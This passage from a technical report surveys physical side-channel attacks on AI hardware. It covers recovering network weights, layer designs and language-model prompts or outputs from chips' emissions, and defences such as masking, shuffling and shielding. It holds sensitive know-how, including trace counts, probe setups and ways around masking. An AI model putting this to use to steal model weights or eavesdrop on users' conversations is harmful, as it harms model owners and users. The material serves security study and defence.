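| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 20,000 |
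| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | more than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18, both standard image classifiers, have about the same number of weights, so depth seems to affect the effort of recovering weights more than size does. That contradicts the expectation in *CSI Neural Network* that effort would grow in proportion to size. The 200,000-trace attempt on ResNet-18 used about 2,400 hours of graphics card time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent, and failed in the second-to-last layer.

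Qaiss and colleagues describe the number of traces needed as growing exponentially with the number of layers. In VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for an approximate copy of the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. Doubling at every layer would put the eleventh at 256,000, but 20,000 were enough for the whole network, so the growth is not a clean exponential. The evidence also comes from three image classifiers, so although the number of traces clearly rises with depth, the rate for other designs is a guess.

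Weights in deeper layers are harder to recover partly because the data becomes less varied as it moves through the network. A cipher scrambles its data, so even its last steps process numbers that look random. An image classifier instead reduces thousands of pixel values to a choice among ten labels, and its deeper layers receive similar numbers from very different pictures. Many of these numbers are zero, because a common step between layers replaces every negative number with zero. Zero times any weight is zero, so measuring that multiplication gives no information about the weight.

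Attackers can partly get around this by choosing inputs that vary more. Real photographs produced more variety in the deep layers than random pixels did. Qaiss and colleagues also searched for the position in the picture where each weight's inputs varied most. With 40,000 traces, the attack on VGG-11 failed without this step, but with it the recovered model matched the original's accuracy. Random weights were a poor substitute for trained ones. Depending on how the researchers drew them, the computed values either grew too large for the 16-bit format or shrank towards zero, and the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer on.

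Rounding is the second cause. A 16-bit floating-point number keeps only about three significant decimal digits, and the gap between neighbouring values widens as the numbers grow. If the running total is 25, the nearest storable values are about 0.016 away. Multiplying an input of 0.05 by a weight of 0.1 gives 0.005, which is too small to change the total, so the register stays at 25. The same happens for every weight between about −0.15 and 0.15, so the attacker cannot tell these weights apart using that input.

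The attacker needs inputs large enough for the correct weight and its nearest neighbour to give different totals, and these become rarer as the total grows. Qaiss and colleagues found that the two totals were identical about a quarter of the time at the start of a sum, about half the time after one addition, and nearly always towards the end of long sums.

The attack can also get the signs of the weights wrong. If all the inputs to a kernel are zero or positive, reversing the sign of every weight in it reverses the sign of every total. That changes only the sign bit, so the correlation barely changes. In the small classifier, the attack sometimes recovered the weights for one of the ten labels with their signs reversed, and the copy then consistently got that label wrong. An attacker with a few labelled pictures can spot the error and flip the signs back.

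Errors then carry over from one weight to the next, as in the example with 2 and 4, though less than one might expect. Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount and found that, within a few additions, more than 80% of the totals were the same as before. Rounding hides the attacker's small errors as well as information the attacker could use.

Real measurements produce larger mistakes. To estimate how noisy a real attack is, Qaiss and colleagues repeated the *BarraCUDA* experiment in simulation and raised the noise until they recovered about as many weights correctly as in the original. Like the original, the simulation used random weights and supplied the correct earlier values at every step, so errors did not carry over. With 12.24 million traces, they recovered about 86% of the first layer's weights exactly and 76% of the second's.

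The next attack targeted a trained version of the same network, used realistic images, and made the attacker rely on its own earlier guesses. With the same noise and number of traces, it exactly recovered only 33.9% of the 864 first-layer weights and 1.74% of the 288 second-layer weights, or five weights.

This experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the drop came from errors carrying over. A drop between the layers is what one would expect if they did, because an attacker who has two-thirds of the first layer wrong uses wrong inputs for every guess about the second. Noise also makes it harder to rule out the look-alikes that Fillo and colleagues found, such as a weight at half its true value, which does far more damage than a rounding error. For the first weight in a kernel, doubling or halving the guess nearly always leaves the predicted bit count the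 same or changes it by one, a difference that noise can easily hide.

### How much of the model a thief needs

A thief does not need to recover every bit of the weights. Qaiss and colleagues could not recover the small classifier exactly with 150,000 noise-free traces, but 5,000 traces gave them a copy as accurate as the original. The copy was also about as useful for designing adversarial examples, which are slightly altered pictures that trick the model into giving wrong answers. This supports the point in *CSI Neural Network* that an approximate copy is good enough, as do the four-bit versions of large language models.

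Approximation helps much less when the measurements are noisy. The simulated signal from a 16-bit register is at most 16 bit flips. When Qaiss and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 4 flips, they needed about 200,000 traces to make a working copy of the small classifier. At 8 flips they needed 400,000, and at 16 even 800,000 were not enough. At a noise level of 850, which reproduced the results of *BarraCUDA*, they recovered 38.3% of the small classifier's first layer exactly.

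The figure of 850 is rough because it comes from one experiment on an older board, and better methods would lower it. In *Kraken*, combining several moments cut the number of traces needed for one weight from an average of 100,000 to 300,000 down to 10,000. Since the number of traces grows with the square of the noise, this is equivalent to cutting the noise by a factor of three to five. Even if every weight benefited equally, the noise would still be far above the levels at which the simulated attack produced a working copy.

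An attacker could also settle for the first few layers. They can tell roughly where recovery starts to fail, because the best candidate no longer stands out from the rest. Qaiss and colleagues kept the well-recovered layers, reset the others and trained the whole network on up to 50,000 labelled images. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer images they needed to come within about one percentage point of the original's accuracy. A competitor who wants to copy a camera's image classifier could save significant money this way. The savings would be much smaller for a large language model, because the first few layers are a small part of it and the attacker would still have to pay for most of the training.

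These attacks are most plausible against small networks with integer weights. Adding 8-bit products in a 32-bit register involves no rounding, which removes one of the two main obstacles. Many cheap devices use this format, and *Kraken* used it too. Qaiss and colleagues left integer arithmetic for later work and acknowledge that it may be easier to attack.

The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) reports that an attack called NNLeak extracted full models from AI accelerators through power analysis. Qaiss and colleagues, writing later, know of no attack on an edge device that has recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth. Both claims can be true if the networks NNLeak extracted were shallow.

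Other methods may also do better than correlation. Qaiss and colleagues point to work by Coqueret and colleagues, who use a chip's radiation only to learn whether individual neurons are on or off, then calculate the weights from the inputs at which the neurons switch. Such attacks have so far worked mainly on small networks that use high-precision arithmetic.

The number of weights in the largest models is itself an obstacle. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion. At the *BarraCUDA* rate of six minutes per weight, just testing the candidate values would take one graphics card about two million years. Qaiss and colleagues think current techniques are unlikely to scale to models of this size.

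In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues answer that an attacker may not need all the weights. Many companies take an open model, which anyone can download, and adapt it with a method known as low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original weights W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to them:

W′ = W + B · A

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. If B and A are each 16 numbers wide, together they contain only 65,536, or 1/64 as many. An attacker who recognises the open model can download W and has to recover only B and A.

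By this argument, the attacker has far fewer weights to recover. Depth may also be less of a problem, because the adapted model behaves much like the open one and the attacker can estimate the inputs to the deeper layers before recovering any weights. But Horvath and colleagues did not test this on adaptation weights. The three weights they targeted from a metre away belonged to the ordinary matrices of Llama 3.2 1B. At 44 unknown bits per weight, recovering the 65,536 weights in the example would require about a billion billion predicted sums for every input the attacker measures. A developer can also add B · A into W before shipping the product. The chip then never multiplies by the thin matrices, so the attacker has to work from the full ones.

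The argument also applies only to companies that build on open models. Their secret is the adaptation, which may reflect valuable customer data or expertise but costs far less to train than the base model. A thief can't use this shortcut against an unpublished frontier model, because there is no public W to start from.

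## Learning a model's design, prompts and outputs from its emissions

Horvath and colleagues' attacks on weights assume the attacker already knows the network's design. An attacker can often read that design from the chip's emissions, sometimes from the next room. Researchers have also used a probe against the circuit board to recover words that a language model produced.

### Why layers are easier to read than weights

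To recover a weight, an attacker has to detect a few bit flips in a particular clock cycle. A layer runs for thousands or millions of cycles, as the chip reads inputs and weights from memory, multiplies them and writes the results back. The strength and rhythm of this activity depend on the layer's type and size, and barely on the exact values. An attacker can therefore average over long stretches of a recording and see where one layer stops and the next begins.

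A model's design also contains much less information than its weights. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) counted 5,528 possible configurations for one layer of a typical image network. Specifying one of them takes about 12 bits, so the design of MobileNet V1, an image classifier with 28 layers, takes about 350 bits. Its 4.2 million weights, at 8 bits each, take about 34 million bits.

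### Reading layers from the next room

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, worked out network designs from a graphics card's magnetic field, but they had to attach their sensor to the card's power cable. In *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues worked from 2 metres away, targeting an Nvidia RTX 2080, a consumer card. The card's memory clock continuously radiates a signal, and memory traffic changes its strength. Nvidia's cards vary the clock frequency slightly to meet rules on radio interference, which spreads the signal over a range of frequencies, but Liang and colleagues largely reversed this in software.

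They then identified the layers of two image classifiers by eye. A convolutional layer, which slides kernels across the image, appeared as an arc that began with strong spikes and ended in a gap. They could still recognise the layers through a 16 cm drywall partition.

The length of each stretch of signal reveals the layer's size. For one input size, the signal from a layer with 32 kernels lasted about 14,200 samples of the recording, one with 64 kernels about 27,500 and one with 128 about 52,800. Repeated runs varied by only a few hundred samples, so these layers are easy to tell apart. Other pairs overlapped in length, and Liang and colleagues suggest comparing several runs to separate them. They had trouble telling very short layers apart, and very small images produced too little signal to distinguish any layers.

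In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to identify a model's layers from a graphics card's radiation, an attack they call ModelSpy. They generated 2,560 network designs for training. For 2,300 of these, they recorded only memory activity on their own cards. This data is easy to collect because the profiling software that records it also labels each moment with the layer then running. They recorded radiation for the other 260 and used it to finish the training. They then tested the attack on another 260 designs, with 2 to 152 layers, running on five Nvidia consumer cards released between 2020 and 2023 (the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti), with the antenna 1 metre away.

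ModelSpy needs about an eighth of a second of signal, which it reduces to one value per tenth of a millisecond. Each value averages over more than 100,000 of a card's clock cycles, which would hide the effect of a single weight, but most layers last long enough to show up.

ModelSpy's best-known result is that it matched 97.6% of these time steps to the right type of layer. Long layers count for more in this figure. If one layer lasts 95 milliseconds and five others last 1 millisecond each, an attacker who misses all five short layers still scores 95%. The AlphaGalileo press release *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed* overstates the result by presenting 97.6% as the accuracy for the model's core structure.

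A better measure of structure is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the recovered list of layers into the true one. This averaged 14% of the list's length. It was about 5% for variants of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and 20% for the much deeper ResNet-101. ModelSpy also correctly recovered 94.0% of the layers' settings, such as kernel size.

Walls made little difference to these results, but distance mattered a lot. The table shows results for 100 designs tested on one card, the RTX 3060 Ti.

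| Condition | Time steps matched to the right layer type | Layer settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in between | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 1 metre from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Antenna 5 metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |

Xiao and colleagues put ModelSpy's working range at 6 metres. At 7 metres, it matched only 42.3% of the time steps correctly. In a preliminary test, a dish antenna worked from more than 10 metres.

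The attacker also needs a similar card to train on. When Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy on one card and tested it on another of the same generation, it matched 91.6% of time steps for the 30 series and 85.5% for the 40 series. When the two cards were from different generations, the average was 70.5%.

Xiao and colleagues propose jamming the signal with radio noise or running dummy networks on the same card to mask the real one. Jamming could disrupt Wi-Fi, because the leak covers a wide band that Wi-Fi also uses, and dummy networks make answers slower. Metal enclosures are another remedy, and they don't slow down the computation.

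### Probing small accelerators

Kurian and colleagues attacked the Edge TPU, Google's small accelerator for cameras and similar devices. They removed the fan and heat sink from a development board and placed a probe over the chip. They ran every candidate for the first layer on the device and kept the one whose radiation best matched the victim's, a method that required no neural network trained in advance. They then fixed that layer and did the same for the next. Testing two layers together would take about 30 million runs, but testing them one at a time takes about 11,000. Each layer took about three hours, so the deepest model they tested, with 242 layers, would take about a month.

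Kurian and colleagues recovered 99.91% of the settings on average across 18 published models, and made no mistakes on 14 of them. A typical error was reading 965 nodes as 963. The 99.91% does not cover how the layers connect. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers combine the outputs of several earlier ones, and the researchers assumed that the attacker would guess these connections correctly. They could detect some of the connections by setting the weights of the victim's layers to zero, one layer at a time, and looking for a drop in activity, but someone who can do that already has a lot of control over the model. Even the basic attack requires the attacker to run their own models on the device.

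Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, recovered settings of the hardware rather than the network. A dataflow accelerator processes all of a network's layers at once, each on different data. The team built one on a reconfigurable chip to run a five-layer network that reads handwritten digits. They made eight versions, combining one, two, four or eight times the basic number of parallel units with 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. Their sensor was a circuit on the same chip, so the attacker has to share the chip with the victim, which some cloud services allow.

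Researchers identified the degree of parallelism and the number format from one recording with more than 95% accuracy, and averaging four recordings raised this to 99.96%. They only had to distinguish eight versions, and they assumed that the attacker knew the network and the software that generated the circuit. Still, an attacker needs to know both settings before trying to recover the weights.

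### Recovering words from a language model

The timing of layers does not reveal what a user typed. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) found that the last large calculation before each new token produces a signal that depends on the text. By then the model has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, which has 2,048 entries in Llama 3.2 1B, the model they attacked. The model multiplies this list by a matrix with one row for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, which the model uses to choose the next token.

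The calculation suits an attacker because anyone can download Llama's matrix, which leaves the hidden state as the only unknown. The chip also reuses the hidden state's 2,048 numbers in every row, so a single recording contains many traces of each.

Alhalawani and colleagues ran the model on the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, with a probe on the underside of its circuit board. They trained a neural network to tell apart 50 words about health and private matters, such as "cancer" and "depression". It identified the right word in 97.2% of test recordings after training on about 1,700 recordings of each word, and in 89% after training on 250 of each. When the model produced a medical word that wasn't on the list, the neural network often chose one from the list with high confidence, so an attacker could at least learn that the subject was medical.

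They then estimated the whole hidden state and multiplied it by the public matrix, a method that could in principle reveal any word. For the 50 training words, the right token ranked first among 128,256 tokens in 94.3% of recordings. For 25 words not used in training, the right token ranked in the top 100 in 67% of recordings, but essentially never in the top five.

The hidden state also reflects the user's prompt. Alhalawani and colleagues trained another model to turn hidden states back into prompts, using about 2.6 million examples generated in software without any measurements. When they applied it to the recordings, it recovered the keyword from the prompt in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. But each prompt was an instruction to say "hello" and then the keyword, so the keyword was also in the output. The result therefore gives little evidence of how much of an ordinary, longer prompt an attacker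 could recover.

The test conditions also favoured the attacker, because the processor ran at a fixed speed, an electronic signal marked the start of each calculation, and the training and test recordings came from the same collection. Alhalawani and colleagues think an attacker could succeed without these advantages, and they leave graphics chips for later work.

Images can leak too. In *Leaking at the Edge* (2026), Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed images from the radiation an Edge TPU emitted while processing them. Less detailed information may be detectable from farther away, since Horvath and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates affects its far-field signal.

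### What a design is worth without the weights

Stealing only the design mostly saves a competitor some experiments, because they still need data and have to pay for training, which is the expensive part. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt four image classifiers from their emissions, and the copies came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. But they trained the copies on the same data and with the same settings, which a thief would seldom have.

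The design is more useful for attacking a model than for copying it. Attackers who cannot inspect a model often build adversarial examples on a stand-in, which works better if the two models have similar designs. When Xiao and colleagues used the recovered designs for their stand-ins, attacks on one set of images succeeded 54% of the time on average, compared with 31% for a mixture of common designs. Knowing the model's family may be enough, since attacks on ResNet-101 built with the smaller ResNet-34 succeeded 56% of the time, the same as with the recovered design.

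If the victim adapted an open model, the design may also reveal which one, and the attacker can then download most of the weights.

Recovered prompts and outputs reveal the user's conversation, but they don't give the attacker the model. Keeping the weights secret makes this eavesdropping harder, because an attacker without the model's vocabulary matrix cannot turn an estimated hidden state into words. But the 50-word attack needs only labelled recordings from a second device running the same model, so a product that anyone can buy remains exposed to it.

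### Racks that serve many requests at once

Most of these experiments recorded one chip running one model for one user. A data-centre server handles many requests together in a batch, which affects the recovery of a model's design differently from the recovery of conversations.

Batching probably makes the design easier to read. The server runs the whole batch through each layer together, so each layer takes longer and produces more activity. Xiao and colleagues tested batches of 64 to 784 images, and Liang and colleagues had the most trouble with small batches. The design also stays the same from one request to the next, so an attacker can combine recordings of different users' requests. Lomet and colleagues averaged recordings with different inputs in this way.

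*Energon* (2025) reports that the power draw of data-centre chips differed visibly between transformers, the type of network behind language models, according to their number of layers and attention heads (parallel units within a layer). But in the main test each chip ran one model 100 times in a row. Real servers add new requests to a batch that is already running, so work on new prompts overlaps with work on older answers. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), power then depends largely on how many requests are active and whether the chip is processing any prompts. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) found that larger batches raised the average power of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips for two very different large models. An attacker who sees high power draw therefore can't easily tell a larger model from a busier server, though finer measurements of individual layers might still show the difference.

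Batching is a serious obstacle to recovering one user's words. In a batch of 64, the other 63 requests act as noise. If all 64 contribute equally, the signal-to-noise ratio for any one of them is at most 1/63, so by the 28/ρ² rule the attacker needs at least about 1,800 traces. The server generates each token of a private conversation only once, so the attacker gets one trace of it. Combining many moments within that trace, as Alhalawani and colleagues did, would help, but nobody has shown that it is enough.

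Large models also run on many chips at once. Xiao and colleagues expect that when different chips handle different layers, an attacker would need several antennas to separate their signals, and leave this for future work. In a rack, similar chips sit close together and run at similar clock frequencies. Interference from a single Wi-Fi access point a metre away, on a slightly different frequency, reduced ModelSpy's performance by nearly nine percentage points. If the chips share the work of every layer, they may stay synchronised and strengthen each other's periodic signal, but neighbouring machines running other models would still interfere.

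Data-centre accelerators also have their memory in the same package as the processor, while consumer cards have it on the surrounding circuit board. The shorter wires probably radiate less, but the voltage regulators, which Xiao and colleagues identify as another source, remain. An attacker also needs a similar chip to train on. Renting one in the cloud would provide the memory activity but not the radiation, which the attacker has to record while physically near the machine.

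Most of these obstacles don't apply to a phone, camera or robot. One chip usually serves one user, the Edge TPU cannot process batches, and an attacker can buy a second unit to practise on.

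## Computing in ways that leak less

The maker of a phone or robot cannot stop its owner from holding a probe to it, but can change the computation so that the probe picks up less. Cryptographers have two established methods, masking and hiding. Masking mixes fresh random numbers into the data so that the values inside the chip no longer correlate with the secret. Hiding leaves the values unchanged but makes them harder to find in the probe's recording.

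### Splitting a number into random shares

Correlation power analysis relies on predicting a running total from a guessed weight, and masking makes that total unpredictable. Suppose the weight is 3, the input is 5, and the chip counts modulo 256 (after 255 it returns to 0). Before each run, the chip draws a random number r from 0 to 255 and replaces the weight with two shares, r and 3 − r.

| | Run with r = 200 | Run with r = 17 |
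|---|---|---|
| First share | 200 | 17 |
| Second share | 59 | 242 |
| First share × 5 | 232 | 85 |
| Second share × 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Sum of the two products | 15 | 15 |

The chip gets 15 without multiplying by 3. The first share is random by design. The second is random too, because as r runs through its 256 possible values, 3 − r takes each value from 0 to 255 exactly once. The same is true of 7 − r, so someone who measures only one share, or a product computed from it, learns nothing about whether the weight is 3 or 7. The chip can add up all of a neuron's products this way, keeping a separate total for each share.

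Splitting the input can also hide the weights. *MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019) was the first hardware design to protect a neural network with masking. Its network read handwritten digits and had about 2.9 million weights, each +1 or −1. The chip split every pixel a into a random number r and a − r, so an attacker who knew the pixel no longer knew what the weight was multiplying.

The network used ordinary rather than modular arithmetic, which created a new leak through the sign of a − r. The result is positive about 75% of the time for a bright pixel (above 128) but 25% of the time for a dark one. Dubey and colleagues computed the sign with paired circuits that draw nearly the same power whatever the answer, but a statistical test could still distinguish the two signs after 40,000 traces. Later designs use modular arithmetic with a modulus large enough that real totals rarely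 wrap round.

Splitting each weight into two shares, r and the weight minus r, suits the integer weights on many small devices but not the 16-bit floating-point numbers common in larger models. If the weight is 0.1 and r is 1,000, the second share rounds to −1,000, so the shares add up to 0 instead of 0.1.

### Why ReLU needs its own circuit

Many networks apply ReLU between layers to replace every negative number with zero. Applying it to each share separately gives the wrong answer. In the modular arithmetic used here, the values from 128 to 255 stand for negative numbers, so in the first run above ReLU would turn 232 into 0 and leave 39 alone. The shares would then add up to 39 instead of 15. The right answer depends on the sign of the sum, which the chip has to find without adding the shares, because masking is meant to hide the sum.

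The sign depends on the carries in a bit-by-bit addition, and working out a carry takes AND operations, which give 1 only when both inputs are 1. Suppose the chip holds bit a as two shares with a = a₁ ⊕ a₂, and bit b in the same way. Then

a AND b = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂

The two middle terms mix the halves that the chip has to keep apart. A masked AND gate therefore combines each of them with the same fresh random bit s:

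- first share of the result: a₁b₁ ⊕ (a₁b₂ ⊕ s)
- second share of the result: a₂b₂ ⊕ (a₂b₁ ⊕ s)

The two copies of s cancel if the shares are combined. The gate also needs registers to hold the randomised terms, because signals arrive at slightly different times and could briefly combine the wrong shares. One AND becomes four, plus the extra logic and a random bit. Three shares need nine products, and the work in these steps grows with the square of the number of shares.

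Once the chip holds the sign bit in shares, it computes ReLU by ANDing the inverted sign bit with every other bit of the total. *BoMaNet* (2020), a later design, masked every step of a network in hardware, with dedicated circuits for both the sums and the non-linear steps.

### How attackers get round masking

Each share alone reveals nothing about the secret, but the two together determine it. Suppose a secret bit is split into two one-bit shares. If the secret is 0, the shares are both 0 or both 1, so the chip handles either zero or two 1s. If the secret is 1, the shares differ, so the chip always handles exactly one. The average number of 1s is the same in both cases, but the spread is different. An attacker can therefore square each measurement's distance from the average and run the usual correlation on the squares. Cryptographers call this a second-order attack.

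Dubey and colleagues tried this on their own design. With the random numbers switched off, an ordinary attack succeeded after 200 traces. With masking on, the ordinary attack still failed at 100,000 traces, but a second-order attack succeeded after about 3,700. Masking had raised the number of traces an attacker needed only about 18-fold, on a test board with very little noise.

Noise hinders second-order attacks more than ordinary ones because squaring the measurements amplifies it. When noise is high, doubling its variance doubles the number of traces an ordinary attack needs but roughly quadruples the number for a second-order attack. Designers therefore often combine masking with hiding. In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021) added shuffling to a masked accelerator to obstruct a straightforward second-order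 attack.

Neural networks can be easier to attack because an image network uses each weight many times in one run. If the chip splits a weight into two shares only once and multiplies the same share by thousands of known inputs, an attacker could try to recover that share from a single trace, and then the other. Splitting the weight more often would prevent this but would require more random numbers.

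Masking also assumes that the two shares leak independently, and heat can break that assumption. In *Bake It Till You Make It*, Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues (2024) attacked ModuloNET, a masked network on a reconfigurable chip. They heated the chip by feeding it inputs that made its memory keep writing alternating patterns, and a first-order leak reappeared.

### Shuffling, delays and noise

Shuffling means doing a neuron's multiplications in a new random order on every run. With 16 multiplications, a given weight is used at a given moment in one run out of 16. The correlation ρ at that moment falls to about a sixteenth, so by the 28/ρ² rule the attacker needs 256 times as many traces. The attacker can do better by adding up the measurements from all 16 moments. The sum always includes the moment when the weight is used, but it has 16 times the noise variance, so the attacker needs 16 times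 as many traces. Shuffling N operations therefore multiplies the number of traces needed by between N and N².

Measurements fit this range. In *PermuteV*, Narkthong and Xu (2025) built shuffling into a small processor core and attacked a sum of 16 weights. Recovering the first weight took 213 traces without protection, about 50,000 (about 235 times as many) when the core shuffled in blocks of four, and 5,238 (about 25 times as many) with blocks of eight. An attacker who had to rely on earlier guesses recovered none of the other weights with a million traces, because each running total depended on an unknown order.

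These tests used random inputs, which may make the defence look stronger than it is. An attacker who sets every input but one to zero gets a final total that depends on a single weight, whatever the order of the operations. An earlier design by Brosch and colleagues also shuffles the neurons, which makes it harder to tell which neuron that total belongs to.

The shuffled order can itself leak. Software usually shuffles with the Fisher-Yates algorithm, which picks each position by dividing a random number and keeping the remainder. Ganesan and colleagues showed that the division's power draw reveals the remainder, so an attacker can put the pieces of the trace back in order. Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025), in *Make Shuffling Great Again*, repaired the algorithm by masking the random number and avoiding a division that would reveal the position. They cite an estimate that attacking a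 shuffled network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons would take 47 million traces, which they call impractical, but at a thousand runs a second, someone who owns the device could collect them in about 13 hours.

Randomly skipping operations can fail in a similar way. MACPruning, one such defence, skips some of the multiplications that matter least to the answer. In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it from its published description and found that skipped, optional and essential multiplications left differently shaped patterns in the power trace. They sorted the pieces of the trace by shape, kept the essential ones and ran an ordinary correlation attack, which recovered 96% of the important weights among the first eight of each neuron.

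Random delays, or timing jitter, blur the trace without changing the order of operations. According to *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024), one such defence on a microcontroller added 2.8% to 11% to the running time of a layer with 4,096 neurons. Attackers can counter jitter by realigning the traces or averaging over neighbouring moments. The Jetson Orin Nano has natural jitter because its scheduler does not always run the same threads in the same clock cycle, and Horvath and colleagues got a clearer signal from it by averaging over three to five cycles.

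Adding noise, for example by running dummy circuits, increases the number of traces an attacker needs in proportion to the noise variance. It also uses power.

These hiding methods don't remove the leak, and they help most on chips that are already hard to read. Suppose shuffling multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs by 16, and jitter and noise multiply it by 10 each, for a total factor of 1,600. If recovering a weight from a microcontroller took 300 traces before, it would now take 480,000, which takes eight minutes at a thousand runs a second. On the Orin Nano, the average would rise from 300,000 traces to 480 million, which would take roughly five months to collect at 3 million a day.

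### Protecting a chip that nobody can change

Most of these defences need control over individual operations, which the buyer of a finished accelerator doesn't have. The Edge TPU, for example, runs a fixed set of operations and cannot choose between two branches of a program. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) put the randomness into the model instead, by training several versions of each layer and having the chip use a random one on each run.

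During training, each batch of examples went through a random combination of versions and updated only those, so that any combination would work. An extra term in the training objective increased the differences between versions of the same layer. To select a version without branching, the chip multiplies the chosen one by 1 and the others by 0, then adds the results. The compiler requires fixed weights in convolutional layers, so for those layers the chip runs every version in random order and keeps one output.

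Switching versions leaves the average signal about the same but adds variance. Kurian and colleagues derive a limit on the t-score of the standard leakage test:

t ≤ K / √(A · (V − 1)/V · d² + B)

V is the number of versions, d is the distance between the two most similar ones, and K, A and B are constants of the chip and the measurement. The factor (V − 1)/V is a half for two versions and never reaches 1, so adding versions soon stops helping much. Making the versions more different helps more, but in the tests the two most similar ones grew more alike as versions were added.

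With two versions and 100,000 traces, the t-score for the second layer of a small digit-recognition network fell from 312 to 101. Because t grows with the square root of the number of traces, reaching the old score would take about 9.5 times as many. The first layer's score fell only from 155 to 152. Kurian and colleagues attribute this to leakage from the inputs, which an attacker already knows, so the score is a poor measure of how well that layer's weights are protected.

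Another test used eight versions trained to differ much more. Most of the second layer stayed below the 4.5 threshold, but the test used only 20,000 traces. With 100,000, the same leak would score more than twice as high.

The defence was judged by leakage tests, not by attempts to recover weights. The design may help an attacker because any version of one layer works with any version of the next, so stealing one version of each is enough. Multiplying by 0 or 1 may also reveal in the trace which version the chip selected.

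### What protection costs

*Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues) describes a more recent masked accelerator that programmers can control from ordinary C code. An attack succeeded on the unmasked version after 6,000 traces but still failed on the masked version after a million. The table compares the masked accelerator's overhead with that of the other designs.

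| Design | Running time | Hardware, memory or model size |
|---|---|---|
| *MaskedNet* | 2.3 times | 2.7 times the logic |
| *BoMaNet* | 3.5% more | 5.9 times the logic and registers |
| Masked accelerator by Dubey and colleagues | 2 times | 8,778 logic elements and registers, about half of BoMaNet's total |
| Shuffling core by Narkthong and Xu | almost unchanged | 4% to 6% more logic |
| Repaired shuffling by Puškáč and colleagues | 0.5% to 4% more than ordinary shuffling | extra memory of twice the largest layer |
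| Edge TPU digit reader, 2 to 8 versions | 3.4 to 5.6 times | model 2.3 to 4.3 times as large |
| Edge TPU image classifier, first two layers only, 3 versions | 3.2 times | model 4% larger |

These protections are most useful on devices that attackers can hold, and some of those devices can tolerate the slowdown. The image classifier in the last row went from 20 to 62 milliseconds per picture, or from about 51 pictures a second to 16. That would be fast enough for a doorbell camera but probably not for a car's obstacle detector. Low-overhead shuffling makes sense on small processors that do their multiplications one by one. Graphics chips and TPUs do many at once, so there is little order to shuffle.

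Masking a whole frontier model would be very expensive. Doubling the running time would mean buying about twice as many accelerators for the same traffic, and the real cost would probably be higher because large models use floating-point numbers and their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on secret weights. Masking those multiplications produces the same awkward cross terms as masking an AND gate. Nobody has yet shown that a probe can recover weights from a data-centre accelerator, and the operator controls who gets near one.

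Masking only the cryptographic engine is a much better tradeoff. The engine takes up little of the chip and uses integer operations on short keys, which an attacker can extract far more easily than the weights. Masking roughly doubles the area of a compact AES circuit, and Google's OpenTitan security chip already uses this kind of masking. But it does not protect the weights after decryption, so the owner of a robot can still probe the multipliers that process them.

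A company that adapts a public model can also mask only what it changed. The accelerator by Dubey and colleagues can switch masking on or off for each layer, and it runs unmasked layers about twice as fast as masked ones. Masking only the changed layers works well if the company retrained only the last layers, because no public layers follow them.

Low-rank adaptation is harder to protect this way because it changes layers throughout the model. In the earlier example, the two thin matrices hold 1/64 as many numbers as the full one, so masking their multiplications would add only a percent or two to the arithmetic. But the chip then adds their output to the public matrix's output, and if this step is unmasked, an attacker who knows the inputs can calculate the public part and subtract it to find the secret part. The masking therefore has to continue into the steps that follow, including the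 non-linear ones, which adds back much of the arithmetic saved. If the developer merges the matrices before shipping, the full merged matrices need masking instead.

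## Shielding devices, racks and rooms

Masking and shuffling change what a chip gives off. A metal enclosure leaves the chip alone and weakens its signal on the way to the attacker, so it costs no computing time and works with any accelerator. Engineers measure the effect as shielding effectiveness, in decibels:

SE = 20 · log10(field without the shield / field with the shield)

Every 20 dB of shielding means an attacker needs 100 times as many traces, so an enclosure rated at 100 dB multiplies the number by ten billion. Collecting data as good as the 2 million traces from the 1-metre test in *Kraken* would then take more than 600,000 years at a thousand traces a second. Companies sell rooms with this rating, but a computer inside one still needs power, cooling, data and repairs, each of which requires an opening in the metal.

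### What a metal wall does to a wave

A radio wave that hits metal pushes the metal's electrons back and forth. The moving electrons produce a wave of their own, which sends most of the energy back the way it came. The amount reflected depends on impedance, the ratio of the electric field to the magnetic field. It is 377 ohms for a radio wave in air and about 0.018 ohms at the surface of copper at 2.5 GHz. The loss from reflection at the two faces of a copper wall is therefore

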